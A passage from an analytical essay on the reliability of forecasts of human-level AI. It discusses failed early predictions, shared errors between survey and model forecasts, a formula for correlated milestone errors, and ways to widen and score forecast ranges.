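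Armstrong and Sotala also compared current predictions with 15 that had already failed, and found a similar spread of waiting times. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the failed group could contain hardly any long predictions. A prediction made in 1970, for example, could have failed by 2012 only if it put AI less than 42 years away. Fifteen failures are also too few to show much.

The early failures look less embarrassing in Muehlhauser's review than their reputation suggests. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky strongly denied saying so, and the same article got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Other failures were real, such as those of the mathematician I. J. Good, who guessed in 1962 that an explosive development in machine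 intelligence would come in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date of an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994. But the database that Muehlhauser examined contains only three individual predictions from 1971 to 1992, so there is surprisingly little evidence from those decades for the popular idea that experts have always promised AI in twenty years.

In a companion review of when human-level AI might arrive, Muehlhauser (2016) suggested why even sincere forecasters' dates can carry little information. People with no idea when a technology will arrive may say 10 to 50 years, because less than 10 seems too soon without a clear path and more than 50 seems overconfident. He noticed that the typical forecast had moved later by about a year per year, as one would expect if people were choosing a number of years that felt comfortable. He also found that people rarely changed their date when he changed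 their mind about one part of an argument, perhaps because they had never based the date on the argument.

His own 70% range for human-level AI was about 10 to 120 years, and he was confident that it would not arrive within ten. He was right about the ten years, but nearly everyone else expected the same. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2022, and respondents to the 2016 ESPAI gave the same chance by 2025. Both years passed without it. That is the only test of these forecasts available so far, and it was an easy one because the forecasts gave this outcome a 90% chance.

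Some one-year forecasts have been more informative. Steinhardt's beat a simple trend, and AI Digest's respondents were well calibrated on benchmarks. RAND's review argues that calibration on such questions may not transfer to a vague question about events decades away, and this seems right. The review rates specific dates for AGI as a weak signal but the general movement towards earlier dates as a strong one, partly because surveys, prediction markets and models have all moved the same way. Their agreement supports that rating only if the methods can be wrong independently of one another.

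### Ten early milestones as evidence

The same caution applies to a list of milestones that arrived early, because one improvement in language models can bring many of them forward at once.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. Suppose *n* forecasts have errors of about the same typical size, and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ (the Greek letter rho). If ρ is 0 the errors are unrelated, and if it is 1 they are identical. The average of the *n* errors is then as reliable as the average of

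n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors. For ten milestones and a correlation of 0.5, that is 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5) = 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Adding more milestones hardly helps. With a hundred the number is 1.98, and it can never exceed 2, because the shared half of the error never averages out. With a correlation of 0.2, ten milestones would be worth about 3.6.

Nobody has measured the correlation for AI milestones, so 0.5 is only an illustration. It may well be higher among tasks involving text and code, and lower between those tasks and folding laundry.

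Milestones are evidence about when human-level AI will arrive only if errors in forecasting them are correlated with the error in forecasting human-level AI. Suppose a forecaster's date for human-level AI has a standard deviation, or typical error, of 15 years. Ten milestones have arrived early by an average of one standard deviation, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5 with one another. The best simple correction to the date, in standard deviations, is the 1.8 from the formula times the correlation between the milestones' errors and the error for human-level AI.

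| Correlation with the error for human-level AI | Move the date earlier by | Remaining standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 years | 11 years |
| 0.2 | 5 years | 14 years |
| 0 | 0 years | 15 years |

People who want to move the dates earlier are in effect assuming the first row. Those who doubt that success on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks are assuming something closer to the second or third. Even in the first row the forecaster remains very uncertain, so reaching milestones earlier than expected can justify a large change in the date without making it much more certain.

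Different forecasting methods can share errors too. Muehlhauser noticed that expert surveys agreed with projections of computing power, but suspected that many experts had already seen the projections. In August 2026 Kokotajlo was struck that three methods of estimating when the automated coder will arrive gave almost the same answer "independently". But he had chosen the inputs for all three himself, and the writers concede in a footnote that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Paul Christiano also revised their forecasts in November. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Both were responding to the same METR report as the AI Futures Project, so their revisions do not independently confirm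 the project's.

### Using the forecasts

Most users of AI forecasts should widen the ranges they are given. One way is to change a forecast's inputs and see how far the date moves. In the August update, Kokotajlo used a simple model in which the extra coding speed from AI keeps doubling. He thought AI made programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would require a 20-fold speedup. The extra speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19 times the speed without AI, which takes 4.2 doublings and gives a date of about May 2028. If AI currently makes programmers only 1.2 times as fast, the top of the range METR had measured, the date becomes May 2029. If instead the extra speed doubles every 3.5 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, the date becomes November 2027. These two dates are a year and a half apart, even assuming the doubling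 continues. Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60% to allow for factors it might have missed.

It also helps to ask the same question in several wordings. The 2023 HLMI date differed by 17 years depending on whether respondents were asked to name years or probabilities, so one answer in one format is weak evidence of what a person believes. A user can also vary the definition. Muehlhauser suggested a machine that matches the median worker in 95% of occupations after at most six months' training, at up to 10,000 times the cost. Somebody interested in jobs might instead ask about 70% of occupations at human cost. A forecaster who gives the same date for both definitions has probably not thought much about either.

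Near-term questions with measurable answers deserve more weight than a distant date. The Oxford participants of 2011 also estimated the chance that IBM's Watson would win the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the following month. Their median was 64.5%, and Watson won. One result proves little, but a few dozen such questions would have shown whose probabilities to trust. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but asks for a more precise one, with intermediate predictions that people can check.

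The most useful questions are those to which the competing views imply different answers. Someone who thinks progress carries over from tasks a program can grade to tasks it can't should expect AI to improve soon at work such as choosing good research questions, while a sceptic should expect the gap between the two kinds of task to widen. RAND's review suggests watching whether AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and whether it automates more than half of AI research.

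Finally, users should score forecasts, including those they agree with. Prompt feedback was among the most important of the conditions Armstrong and Sotala listed under which experts tend to judge well. Forecasters of human-level AI had almost none in 2012. They can now get some every few months if somebody writes down the probabilities and the rule for settling them in advance. The AI Futures Project publishes its old dates and grades its own predictions, which makes its reversals easy to mock but also lets outsiders measure them. Its forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is due for scoring in just over a year.
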